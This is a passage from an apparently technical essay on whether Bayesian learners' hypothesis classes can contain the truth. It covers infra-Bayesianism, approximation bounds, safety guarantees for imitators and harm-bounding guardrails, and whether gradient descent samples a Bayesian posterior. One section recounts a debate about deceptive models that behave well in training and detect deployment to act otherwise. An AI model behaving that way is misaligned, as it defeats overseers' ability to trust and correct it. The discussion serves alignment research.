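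The same procedure can, however, help reveal the prior. Falck and colleagues explain that when a predictor has the property, the observations it generates converge to a limiting distribution if it runs for long enough, and the spread of these limits over many runs acts as a posterior. If Laplace's rule starts with seven heads in ten flips and generates thousands more, the final frequency of heads will vary between runs according to the learner's posterior over the coin's bias. If it starts with no flips, the final frequencies will be spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is its prior. An experimenter who knows the true bias can then check whether any run came close to it.

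## Whether a feasible learner can contain the truth, and how close is close enough

Nobody knows the exact truth about the real world, so nobody can check whether a learner's prior includes it. Some researchers think that no learner anyone could build would have a hypothesis that matches the world exactly. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has argued this at length, and her case for infra-Bayesianism starts from it. She developed the theory with Alex Appel and designed it to work without realizability. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges each course of action by its worst expected result over the set.

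### The argument from computational cost

The argument, which Kosoy gave on the podcast AXRP (2021) and which *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* repeats, has three premises.

1. A learner has to compute the predictions of every hypothesis it uses, so each hypothesis costs less to compute than the learner itself.
2. The real world includes the learner and much else, so an exact description of the world costs more to compute than the learner.
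3. A Bayesian learner gives zero prior weight to anything outside its hypothesis class.

If all three are true, the truth has zero prior weight. In Kosoy's words, the agent is "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". She describes Bayesian agents as having a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", since every hypothesis they consider has low complexity. Evidence cannot change this belief, because Bayes' rule never raises a weight of zero.

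Kosoy also reaches the conclusion through self-reference. An agent that hears a prediction of its own next action can do the opposite, so nobody can give it a prediction that is certain to be right. Agents that model each other have a similar problem. If Omega, an imaginary predictor, has a perfect model of Bob, then Bob can't have a perfect model of Omega, because that model would contain a perfect model of Bob himself. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) draws the same conclusion for any agent that acts in the open world.

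The third premise is true by definition, but the other two are open to question.

### Learning a hypothesis without computing it

A commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* offered a counterexample to the first premise. A clique is a group of points in a graph that are all linked to each other, and an independent set is a group in which no two points are linked. Finding the size of the largest clique or the largest independent set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every large graph. Suppose a learner knows that every graph is labeled with the same one of these two sizes, but doesn't know which. It can ask for the label of a graph with n points that are all linked to each other. The largest clique there has n points and the largest independent set has one, so the label identifies the true hypothesis, even though the learner can't compute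 that hypothesis in general. The commenter concluded that the difficulty of learning must depend on the complexity of the whole class, not on how hard the individual hypotheses are to compute.

Kosoy accepted the example but called it mostly immaterial. She thinks it is extremely implausible that anyone could find a hypothesis class that people can specify in practice, that a learner can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the universe. We build learners because there is a lot we don't know, so the class has to be broad and mostly uninformative.

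Her reply turns an impossibility claim into a plausibility claim, which is weaker but probably enough for her purposes. The counterexample also concerns identifying a hypothesis, but a predictor must also compute that hypothesis's predictions. A learner that knows the labels are clique sizes still can't predict the label of a large, unfamiliar graph. Its class contains the truth, but it can't compute the posterior predictive, so the log-loss guarantees describe predictions it cannot make.

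### Predicting without modelling the whole world

The second premise is weaker than it looks, because a predictor doesn't need an exact description of the world. It only needs the distribution of the output y given what it observes, x. If z stands for everything it doesn't observe, that distribution is

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) · P(y | x, z).

The sum can be simple even when z is very complicated. How a coin lands depends on the thumb, the air and the table, and no learner could simulate all of that. But "heads with probability 1/2" may be exactly correct for a learner that sees only the results of earlier flips. In that case, the unmodelled detail is noise, and a class containing a fair coin is realizable.

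Computing P(y | x) can also be much harder than generating the data. Suppose a web page prints a 2,048-bit number followed by its two prime factors. Its author chose the primes and multiplied them, which takes almost no time. Predicting the factors from the number means factoring it, and no publicly known method can do that in a feasible time. If a network does a fixed amount of work for each prediction, its function class therefore contains no function that matches this text.

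Whether such a gap matters depends partly on whether a test of limited size can detect it. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) defines a learned language model as indistinguishable from its training distribution if no test below a certain size that examines the next k tokens (words or pieces of words) gives much different results for the two. A model that treats a cryptographic pseudorandom sequence as fair coin flips could meet this standard, even though the sequence is deterministic. A model that guesses a number's prime factors could not, because multiplying the guesses together easily exposes wrong ones.

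Treating detail as noise can also spoil the part of a prediction that was right. On AXRP, Kosoy describes an endless sequence of bits in which half the positions follow a simple rule and the rest may follow no computable pattern. For example, the odd-numbered bits might always be 0. An infra-Bayesian can adopt that rule as a hypothesis without assigning probabilities to the even-numbered bits, but a Bayesian has to assign them. Suppose a Bayesian has two hypotheses. Under A, odd bits are always 0 and even bits are fair coin flips. Under B, odd bits are 0 with probability 0.9 and even bits are 1 with probability 0.9. If 90% of the even bits turn out to be 1, A's log loss is one bit per pair and B's is only about 0.62. The learner becomes nearly certain of B and keeps assigning a 10% chance to a 1 at each odd position, although A predicted the odd bits perfectly. Adding a third hypothesis with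 A's prediction for the odd bits and B's for the even bits would fix this, so a Bayesian can ignore detail safely only if the hypothesis class also describes the leftover noise reasonably well.

Treating unmodelled detail as noise works less well when that detail responds to the learner. In an example from *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Omega asks Bob one of two yes-or-no questions, and Bob can bet on his answer or decline. He wins $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong. Bob thinks yes and no are equally likely for each question, so he expects to gain five cents per bet. But Omega can predict both the answers and Bob's bets, and it asks a question Bob will get wrong if there is one. Bob therefore wins only when he would be right about both questions, which happens a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents on average. An infra-Bayesian agent declines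 because it judges the bet by the worst way Omega might choose the question.

A Bayesian who also considered the hypothesis "I lose three quarters of my bets" would soon stop betting. The essay objects that this hypothesis requires Bob to accept an odd causal structure, in which his bet appears to influence the right answer. Still, the hypothesis takes little compute, so the example is better evidence that people leave such hypotheses out than that they have to leave them out. Practical evidence for the infra-Bayesian alternative is also preliminary. Aryal and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind, and its worst-case regret (its shortfall from the best possible reward) was lower than a Bayesian agent's, but only in small problems without changing states.

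A learner's own outputs can have a similar effect. If a forecaster publishes a probability p that a bank will fail, some depositors will withdraw their money, and the real probability might become 0.1 + 0.8p. A forecast of 0.2 would then be wrong, because publishing it would make the real probability 0.26, but a forecast of 0.5 would be right. In their 2026 safety argument for an honest predictor, Bengio and colleagues have the predictor estimate what would happen under each forecast it might release. Separate, auditable code then chooses among the forecasts that would come true. This makes the prediction problem well defined, though the predictor still needs a good hypothesis about how depositors behave. Training on a fixed dataset avoids the problem because the data can't react to the network, but the problem starts when people act on the network's outputs.

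### A bound for near misses

Even if Kosoy is right about exact realizability, a learner may do well with a hypothesis that is merely close to the truth. Suppose that a hypothesis Q has prior weight w, and that its predictions have an average KL divergence of δ per observation from those of the true distribution P. The learner's total log loss exceeds Q's by at most log(1/w), whether or not Q is true. Over n observations, Q's own expected loss exceeds that of P by nδ. Therefore

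expected total excess loss ≤ log(1/w) + nδ.

The first term is the loss from having to find Q among the alternatives, and it stops growing, while the second is the loss from Q being wrong and grows with every observation. With w = 2^−100 and δ = 0.01 bits, the first term is 100 bits, and the second overtakes it after 10,000 observations. Until then, the learner's guaranteed bound is at most twice what it would be if Q were true, so for many purposes the problem can be treated as realizable.

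The bound holds for every hypothesis in the class at once, so the hypothesis with the lowest total gives the tightest bound on the learner. The table adds a second hypothesis that has a much lower prior probability but is a hundred times closer to the truth.

| Observations | Bound in bits with w = 2^−100, δ = 0.01 | Bound in bits with w = 2^−1000, δ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 110 | 1,000 |
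| 10,000 | 200 | 1,001 |
| 100,000 | 1,100 | 1,010 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,100 | 1,100 |

The second hypothesis gives the better guarantee after about 91,000 observations. The same trade-off explains why a learner restricted to rational biases can do well on a coin whose bias is irrational. A learner with a rich class of hypotheses can do well even if the class doesn't contain the truth, provided that the better approximations are not too improbable.

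In a neural network with continuous weights, no single weight setting has positive prior probability. A lemma in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2023) implies the same bound for independent data if w is the total prior probability of the weight settings within δ of the truth.

Their main theorem applies when the truth is a ReLU network, meaning one whose units compute max(0, z), and the learner does exact Bayesian inference with a ReLU network at least as deep and wide. The expected total excess loss over n examples is then at most λ log n plus a constant. If the inputs are bounded, λ is half the number of parameters in the true network, however many extra layers the learner has. A true network with ten inputs, twenty hidden units and one output has 241 parameters, so λ is 120.5. After 100,000 examples, the expected excess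 loss on the next one should be at most about 0.0012 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits).

Nagayasu and Watanabe add that the same bound holds when the truth is not a ReLU network, as long as some setting of the weights has a KL divergence δ from the truth that shrinks faster than 1/n. Then nδ goes to zero, so the mismatch adds almost nothing to the total loss over n examples. This condition is demanding. With 100,000 examples, δ has to be well below 0.00001 nats. In their model the noise is normal with variance one, and the KL divergence is half the mean squared difference between the two functions, so the root-mean-square difference between the network's function and the true one has to be well below 0.0045 standard deviations of the noise.

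If the best approximation by a network of fixed size stays some distance from the truth, the network will eventually fail the condition as the amount of data increases, so its size has to grow with the data. But λ counts the parameters of the approximating network, so a better approximation may also increase the first part of the bound.

### Closeness by which measure

The value of δ depends on which inputs it is averaged over. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends a performance guarantee for Bayesian agents to misspecified models. It measures misspecification as the smallest KL divergence between the truth and any model in the class, averaged over a particular distribution of states and actions. A model can be close to the truth on that distribution and far from it elsewhere, just as a straight line fitted to part of a curve can be far from the rest of the curve.

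KL divergence is also stricter than some other measures of closeness, and the difference matters for models that generate long sequences. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) use Hellinger distance, which measures how much two distributions fail to overlap. When the class contains the truth, training on log loss gives a model whose distance from the truth need not grow with sequence length, but under misspecification it can. They construct cases in which some model in the class has a squared distance from the truth of at most ε² over whole sequences of H tokens, but log-loss training gives one whose squared distance is of order ε²H, capped at a constant.

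A simple example suggests how this can happen. Suppose one model is exactly right about 99.9% of sequences but loses 10 bits per token on the rest, so that over 1,000 tokens its average excess loss is 10 bits per sequence. Log-loss training would instead select a model that loses 5 bits on every sequence, although its text would be much less realistic. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no objective that adds up losses token by token can avoid growth in proportion to H. A different estimator can, but it requires an optimization that is impractical for large models. For a language model, then, a nearly perfect setting of the weights must not only exist but also be favored by the training objective.

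### What two safety theorems assume

Cohen and colleagues study an imitator that acts in place of a human demonstrator and can hand control back. It keeps a posterior over the policies that the demonstrator might be following. At each step, it ranks the policies by posterior weight and selects each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight of that policy and all those ranked above it. The probability that it takes a given action is the lowest probability that any selected policy assigns to that action. Suppose it selects two policies, one that brakes with probability 0.7 and accelerates with probability 0.3, and another with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The imitator then brakes with probability 0.7, accelerates with probability 0.1, and asks the demonstrator to act with the remaining probability of 0.2.

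The theorems assume that the demonstrator's true policy is in the class. If its prior weight is w, it remains among the top policies forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. The imitator's requests for help become rare, and an event that would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely. In a simulation, the imitator stood in for a travel agent whose clients leave if the agent's recommendations are clearly wrong. It had about half a million candidate policies, including the true one. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run and no client left. The guaranteed limit on requests for help is much looser. It grows with at least the fourth power of 1/w, so a true policy with a weight of 2^−100 would give a limit of more than 2^400.

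Cohen and colleagues treat approximate realizability as out of scope. They suggest that if the best approximation in the class rarely causes some bad event, the imitator plausibly won't cause it often either, but they do not prove this. Part of the guarantee carries over. Suppose the class contains a policy that is always within δ of the demonstrator's. The imitator learns about the demonstrator only when it asks for help, so the KL divergence between what actually happens and what would happen if the demonstrator followed the approximate policy is at most δ times the expected number of requests. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event then differs between the two cases by at most the square root of half that divergence, in nats.

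With δ = one millionth of a bit and 487 requests, the difference is at most 0.013. With δ = 0.01 bits, the inequality does not limit the difference after 289 requests. So nδ has to be far below one, much as in the condition for ReLU networks, except that n now counts requests for help. Even a difference of 0.013 is too large if the event is a catastrophe that should have a probability of one in a million.

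In 2024, Bengio and colleagues used a similar set of top theories to derive harm bounds for a Bayesian oracle. If α is below 5% of the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 95% the true theory always stays in the set, and the highest harm estimate in the set is an upper bound on the real probability of harm. They tested this bound as a guardrail on a simulated agent that chose among ten actions and "died" if its reward exceeded a threshold. The true theory was one of 1,024 possibilities. With small values of α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and with α close to one it rarely rejected any and the agent often died. The theorem holds for any positive prior weight on the truth, but the guardrail is useful only if that weight is substantial. If the weight were 2^−100, the set would have to admit theories with only about 4 × 10^−32 of the posterior weight, and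 some of those would probably rate nearly any action as harmful.

Bengio and colleagues note that when the true theory is not among the candidates and the data are independent, the theories with the smallest KL divergence from it take its place in their convergence result. The guardrail then limits only the harm that those theories predict, which may be far below the real harm. Suppose an action causes harm once in a thousand times and the best theory says once in a million. The KL divergence between these is only about 0.0085 bits, because rare events have little effect on average log loss, so the theory would count as a good approximation in the example with δ = 0.01. A guardrail that blocks actions whose predicted probability of harm is above one in ten thousand would allow this action, even though guardrails are meant to prevent such rare harms.

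A learner can be safe without being close to the truth if all its errors are on the side of caution. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) points out that when the true dynamics lie outside an agent's set of models, its guarantee still holds if the set's worst-case assessment is at least as pessimistic as the truth. For the oracle, it would be enough for some theory in the top set to overestimate the harm from the action in question. That is easier than finding a perfect theory, but the pessimism needs a separate justification. Bengio and colleagues also list an open problem of whether partial theories could replace complete ones, which would remove the need for a single correct model of everything. Kosoy's hypothesis about the odd bits is a partial theory of this kind.

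Bengio and colleagues (2026) state their safety guarantee relative to the ideal posterior instead of the true distribution. Matching that posterior requires more computation, not more data, so generalization becomes an optimization problem. They acknowledge that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior identifies the relevant hazards. A good hypothesis class is still needed, but the theorems do not address that requirement.

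### The weak point of a safety proof

After Cohen and colleagues published their imitation result, Kosoy and Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, argued online about what kept it from applying to real systems. Hubinger thought the main obstacle was the difference between Bayesian inference and deep learning. The imitator keeps many hypotheses and acts only when they agree, whereas gradient descent finds one model by local search. That model might be deceptive, meaning it behaves well in training to pursue some other goal later. Kosoy replied that any effective learning algorithm has to approximate Bayesian inference in some sense, and that the real weak point was realizability.

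She proposed training a network on many synthetic environments drawn from a broad prior that favours simplicity. The network would earn rewards for accurate predictions and nothing for declining to predict. If the real world is another draw from the same prior, a model cannot distinguish deployment from training, so it cannot behave badly only in deployment. Hubinger answered that a competitive system would need real-world data, such as internet text, and could use that data to detect when it was no longer in training.

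Hubinger and Kosoy meant different things by realizability. Hubinger took it to mean that the true model has some positive prior probability, and objected that this doesn't help if a deceptive model fits the training data equally well and has a higher prior probability. For Kosoy, guarantees in the Bayesian setting scale with the truth's prior probability, so we can treat the true environment as if it were drawn at random from the prior. Hubinger agreed that realizability, defined this way, was the difficult part, but he seriously doubted that the assumption applied in practice.

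The two definitions give very different guarantees. If a network fails in a fraction f of environments drawn from the prior, and the real environment has prior weight w, its probability of failing in the real one is at most f/w. If it gets through a million random test environments without a failure, we can reasonably put f below about three in a million. The chance of failure in the real world is then at most 0.3% if the real world has a weight of 1/1000. If its weight is 2^−100, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing, even though the truth still has positive prior weight. Kosoy's reading avoids this problem by treating the real world as a typical draw from the prior, which is a much stronger assumption than a grain of truth.

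## The argument that training an overparameterized network is Bayesian inference

The guarantees for Bayesian learners depend on the prior probability of the truth, but nobody writes down a prior before training a neural network. Some researchers argue that random initialization supplies one, because it gives every function the network can express some probability of appearing before training. If training then produces each function that fits the data with probability proportional to its prior probability, the trained network is a random draw from a Bayesian posterior. Whether the problem is realizable then depends on how likely a randomly initialized network is to compute something close to the truth.

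The argument has four premises.

1. The network can express the truth, or something close to it.
2. Random weights produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones.
3. Training finds each function that fits the data about as often as Bayesian inference would, if it used the random network's probabilities as its prior.
4. The functions that people want networks to learn are simple in the same sense.

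### Fitting random labels

The usual evidence for the first premise is that Zhang and colleagues trained networks to fit random labels perfectly. This shows that, for each labelling they tried, some setting of the weights reproduces it on the training images, but not what those settings do on other images. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) point out in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* that once a network has fitted its training set, there are still 2^100, or about 10^30, ways to sort 100 new images into two categories. They assume an overparameterized network can produce all of them, which would put the correct labelling in the class along with every wrong one.

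A learner whose hypothesis class contains the truth still needs useful prior weights to generalize. Suppose a learner gave every binary labelling of a large set of images the same prior weight. The problem would be realizable, because the true labelling would have positive weight. But however many labels the learner saw, it would still give each label a probability of 1/2 on the next image, because all labellings of the unseen images would remain equally likely.

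Wilson and Izmailov showed that neural networks aren't the only models that can fit random labels and still generalize well when the labels are correct. Gaussian processes, which are Bayesian learners with a prior directly over functions, usually one that favours smooth functions, did the same on images. For Bayesian neural networks, Wilson and Izmailov found that the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that the prior gives to the whole training set, was much higher for correct labels than for noisy ones. The random-label result is therefore compatible with the Bayesian account, but the account has to explain generalization mostly by how the prior distributes probability over functions.

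### The prior in random weights

The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function that the network computes with those weights. Many settings can give the same function. The prior probability of a function f is the probability that weights drawn from the initialization distribution give f:

P(f) = ∫ 1[M(θ) = f] p(θ) dθ.

Here M is the map, p(θ) is the probability density of the weight setting θ, and the bracket equals one if θ gives f and zero otherwise.

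A network with one weight w and one bias b is small enough to work out by hand. It outputs 1 if wx + b is positive and 0 otherwise, and the only inputs are −1, 0 and 1, so there are eight possible labellings. If w and b are independent standard normal draws, the labellings 000 and 111 each have probability 1/4. The four labellings that switch once, such as 001, each have probability 1/8, and 010 and 101 have probability zero because a straight line can't cross zero twice. If the training data label both −1 and 0 as 0, only 000 and 001 fit, and their posterior probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. One way to sample from this posterior is to keep drawing w and b from the same distribution until they fit the data, a procedure known as guess and check.

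Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, measured P(f) for networks that take seven bits as input and output one bit. There are 128 possible inputs and 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions. They drew random weights 100 million times and recorded which functions the networks produced. To estimate a function's complexity K(f), they measured how far a standard compression method could shorten the list of its 128 outputs. The probabilities fell roughly exponentially with complexity, with an upper bound of the form 2^(−aK(f) + b) for constants a and b.

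This exponential fall matters because the number of functions grows exponentially with complexity. There are about 2^K functions of complexity K, so a learner that treats all functions equally will almost always pick a complicated one. In an ordinary network the two exponentials roughly cancel, so a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any given complexity.

Mingard and colleagues also weakened the preference for simplicity in networks with tanh units by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution, which makes complicated functions more common. They trained networks with the stronger and weaker preferences on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. When the target function was simple, the networks with the weaker preference made significantly more errors. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function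 in those networks, so a preference that large can be too weak to outweigh the number of complicated functions.

Another of their experiments separates the effect of the hypothesis class from that of the prior. They discarded every trained network whose function exceeded some maximum complexity, and varied the maximum. When the maximum was below the target's complexity, the learner usually couldn't fit the training data, a clear case of misspecification. Above the target's complexity, a learner with no preference among functions made more errors as the maximum rose, but the ordinary network's error hardly changed, because a good prior limits the harm from adding unnecessary hypotheses to the class.

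These problems are tiny, and the complexity measure stands in for an uncomputable one, though Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other measures. The second premise still looks sound for ordinary initializations.

### Comparing a million trained networks with the posterior

The third premise is more surprising, because gradient descent follows the slope of the loss from wherever it starts rather than drawing weights at random. The 2020 study by Mingard and colleagues was the first detailed comparison of what the two procedures find.

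They defined a function by the labels it gives to a fixed test set, usually of 100 examples. In the main experiment, they trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to separate even from odd digits, using 10,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They repeated the training a million times with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights using a small batch of examples at a time. Each run began from new random weights and stopped once the network classified every training image correctly. They estimated the probability that SGD finds a given function as the share of runs that produced its labels on the test set. Other experiments used between 10,000 and a million trained networks.

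Guess and check would have taken too long on 10,000 images, so they estimated the posterior another way. As the layers of a random network become infinitely wide, its distribution over functions approaches a Gaussian process. The posterior of a Gaussian process has an exact formula when the loss is squared error. They drew a million functions from that posterior and turned the outputs into labels.

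The two procedures mostly found the same labellings of the test images. The 913 labellings that appeared in both samples made up 99.96% of the posterior's probability and 97.7% of SGD's. A few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the probability under each procedure. For these common labellings, the two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten, although the average probability over all possible labellings is 10^−30. Labellings drawn from the posterior misclassified 1.61% of the test images on average, and the trained networks misclassified 1.88%.

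The correlation also held, though less tightly in some cases, for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), a recurrent network on film reviews, and a small network on radar data about the ionosphere. Some of these experiments used cross-entropy loss, which required a further approximation to the posterior. Adding max-pooling, a component designed for images, to the convolutional network raised the probability of the most accurate function under both the posterior and training.

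Mingard and colleagues concluded that the posterior determines to first order what training finds, and that the optimizer and its settings have second-order effects. With the Adam optimizer and cross-entropy loss, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the test error from 1.13% to 2.67%, and quadrupling the learning rate brought it back down to 2.14%. Under squared error, larger batches instead generalized better. Adam and Adagrad gave similar distributions over functions, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably. These effects are second-order on a scale of thirty orders of magnitude, but batch size affected test error more than the choice between SGD and the posterior did.

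They explain the match by proposing that functions with a large volume of weight settings should also have large basins of attraction, the regions of initial weights from which training arrives at them. If the volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, other influences on training can't change the ranking much. This explanation predicts a weaker match when the volumes are less unequal, and they found one when they randomized 20% of the training labels. The error was 5.8% for the posterior and 13.4% for the trained networks. The functions that appeared in both samples made up only 24.3% of SGD's probability.

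### How much the match proves

Labels on 100 images describe a function only coarsely, since two networks that agree on all 100 count as the same function even if they disagree on every other image. Larger test sets are impractical because doubling the test set roughly squares the number of networks one has to train. The tasks also had only two categories.

The number of matching functions may also overstate the evidence. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were close to independent, so the probability of any labelling is roughly a product of 100 factors, one for each image. Each factor is the image's error rate if the labelling is wrong on that image, and one minus that rate if it is right. Most of the error rates are near zero, so agreement about hundreds of functions may be mostly agreement about which few images are hard and how hard they are.

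They also sampled from the neural tangent kernel, which approximates gradient descent on an infinitely wide network with infinitely small steps. Its average error was 1.69%, between those of the posterior and SGD. Yet its ten million samples included none of a set of functions that together held about a third of SGD's probability. A learner can therefore match SGD's accuracy without matching its distribution over functions, so similar accuracy alone doesn't guarantee the agreement seen between the Gaussian-process posterior and SGD.

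The infinite-width approximation is a more serious limitation. In the Gaussian-process limit, the architecture fixes the similarity between any two inputs before training. Finite networks learn new features by adjusting their hidden layers, which is a large part of why people value them. A match on classifying digits as even or odd, where fixed features already do well, is therefore weak evidence about tasks that require learned features.

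### Tests by random sampling

Researchers have since compared gradient descent with actual draws from the posterior of finite networks. These comparisons test the volume hypothesis, which says that most of the volume of weight settings that fit the training data belongs to those that generalize well. In 2022 Chiang and colleagues reported that guess and check, which draws random weights until some fit the training data, generalized about as well as gradient descent. In 2024 Peleg and Hein found flaws in that comparison and concluded that guess and check was worse, but they could use at most 32 training examples. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used simulation methods from physics to estimate volumes with larger datasets. On four tasks, the low-loss states with the most volume generalized at least as well as SGD's solutions,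 though their advantage shrank in wider networks.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They studied convolutional networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each restricted to +1 or −1, on ten-category versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Guess and check was impossible with 600 examples, so they ran a random walk through the weight settings that becomes less and less likely to return to accuracy levels it has already visited. How strongly the walk must be pushed away from each level to visit all levels equally often shows how many settings lie at that level. The table gives the test accuracy (%) of a typical randomly sampled network that fits all its training data, next to that of the same architecture trained by gradient descent.

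| Training examples | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

Pakman and colleagues emphasize that the gap narrows with more data, which would reconcile the earlier results. But gradient descent did better in every comparison they made, across three architectures, and the gap doesn't narrow on every measure. On Fashion-MNIST, the random network made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 1.4 times as many with 600, but on MNIST the ratio rose from 1.7 to 2.2. Networks with binary weights may also behave differently from ordinary ones, and 600 examples is still very few.

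*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that the sampling claim fails in at least one setting. The task is to reconstruct a low-rank matrix, whose rows are all combinations of a few patterns, from fewer measurements than the matrix has entries. The learner is a simple kind of neural network that represents the matrix as a product of weight matrices. As the network gets wider, guess and check does worse, until it is no better than random weights that ignore the data. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent from small initial weights generalizes well on such problems.

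The central limit theorem explains why for a linear network with one hidden layer. Each entry of the product of the weight matrices is a sum over hidden units, and with enough units the entries behave like independent normal draws. Under that prior, the measurements carry no information about the unmeasured parts of the matrix. The true matrix is in the class, so this is a realizable problem on which sampling from the posterior fails and training succeeds. Sampling fails because of how the prior distributes probability over the class, and gradient descent succeeds because of its own bias. The theorem covers only antisymmetric activations, such as linear ones or tanh, where flipping the sign of the input flips the sign of the output. This excludes the ReLU units used in most of the other experiments. Alexander and colleagues also proved that for linear networks with suitably normalized weights,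 increasing the depth makes guess and check generalize perfectly.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, are sympathetic to the volume account but think its literal form, which they call the strong volume hypothesis, is likely false for real networks. In their view, SGD doesn't distribute solutions within a low-loss region as the posterior would, because its noise is stronger in steeper directions. They favour a weaker version, in which the probability that training ends in a region is proportional to the region's prior volume. As evidence, they trained an image network to do badly on a hidden set of examples while still fitting its training data, and found that it occupied a smaller volume than a normally trained one. This supports a link between volume and generalization, but it doesn't show that training selects regions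 in proportion to their volume.

### Singular learning theory

Another line of work derives the connection between SGD and the posterior from the mathematics of noisy motion. Computing the gradient on small batches adds noise, so the weights move partly at random. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), SGD eventually samples from a tempered posterior if the steps and batches are small and the noise varies slowly across weight space. The temperature rises with the learning rate and falls with the batch size.

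Training may take longer to converge to the posterior than anyone runs it. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) notes that without noise, training can get stuck in a local minimum, whereas the posterior at any positive temperature includes every region in proportion to its probability. Older derivations assumed that the loss around each minimum is bowl-shaped, which is false for networks because some changes to the weights have no effect on the output.

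Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, handles minima of this kind. Its main quantity is the learning coefficient λ, which describes how fast the volume of good weight settings shrinks as one demands a lower loss. If V(ε) is the prior volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ.

With a single weight w and a loss of w², the values of w with loss below 0.0001 form an interval of length 0.02, and λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the interval has length 0.2, and λ is 1/4. A smaller λ means a flatter minimum and more prior probability near it. A minimum where the loss is quadratic in all N directions has λ = N/2, and networks often have much smaller values.

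*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) uses λ to describe the late stages of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, where dead ends and narrow passages slow the weights down. The paper finds that within a region where λ is roughly constant, SGD settles into a tempered posterior adjusted for how easily it can reach each solution. SGD therefore concentrates more on accessible solutions than the true posterior does. This result is local and does not determine which region SGD ends up in.

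Their derivation assumes a "true parameter", a setting of the weights with zero KL divergence from the truth, and so the problem is realizable by assumption. The theory doesn't need this. Suppose the best setting has a KL divergence of δ from the truth. The settings within 1/n of the best have a prior weight proportional to n^−λ. Using that weight in the bound for near misses gives a Bayesian learner's expected total excess loss over n independent examples, up to a constant, as at most

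nδ + λ log n.

Only the first term depends on whether the problem is realizable. An experimenter can estimate λ around a trained network without knowing δ, so the estimate measures how much prior weight lies near the solution but not how far the solution is from the truth.

The same two terms determine which region the posterior favours. If one region has a loss 0.001 nats per example higher than another but a λ lower by 50, the posterior favours the flatter, less accurate region until n reaches about 670,000, when 0.001n overtakes 50 log n. A Bayesian learner would then switch regions, but a network trained by gradient descent might have no downhill path from one to the other.

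### One network or an average over many

Even if training did sample from the posterior, a single trained network would be one draw from it, so its predictions would not be averaged over the posterior. Suppose half the posterior weight is on functions that give the correct answer a probability of 0.99 and half is on functions that give it 0.01. Averaging them gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of one bit. A single draw has an expected loss of about 3.3 bits, because half the time it gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.01.

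Wilson and Izmailov build their case for Bayesian deep learning on this difference. They recommend very flexible models even though they expect the truth to lie outside the model class, as in their airline example. Averaging helps most when many different functions fit the data well, as happens with such models. In their view, ordinary training is a crude approximation to Bayesian inference that replaces the whole posterior with a single point. A deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starts, is a better approximation. They found that ensembles can come closer to the Bayesian predictive distribution than some methods designed to approximate it.

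The argument requires only that some functions with substantial weight come close to the truth, which is weaker than strict realizability. SGD doesn't have to sample exactly from the posterior, since an ensemble only has to include a good variety of plausible functions. But the argument also requires the average to become more certain as data accumulate, and large networks may not meet that condition.

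How much the weights vary does not show how much a network has learned. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a linear network with one input, one output and M hidden units, where the data constrain only a sum of M products of weights. As M grows, the posterior of each weight approaches its prior, even though the predictions are fully determined.

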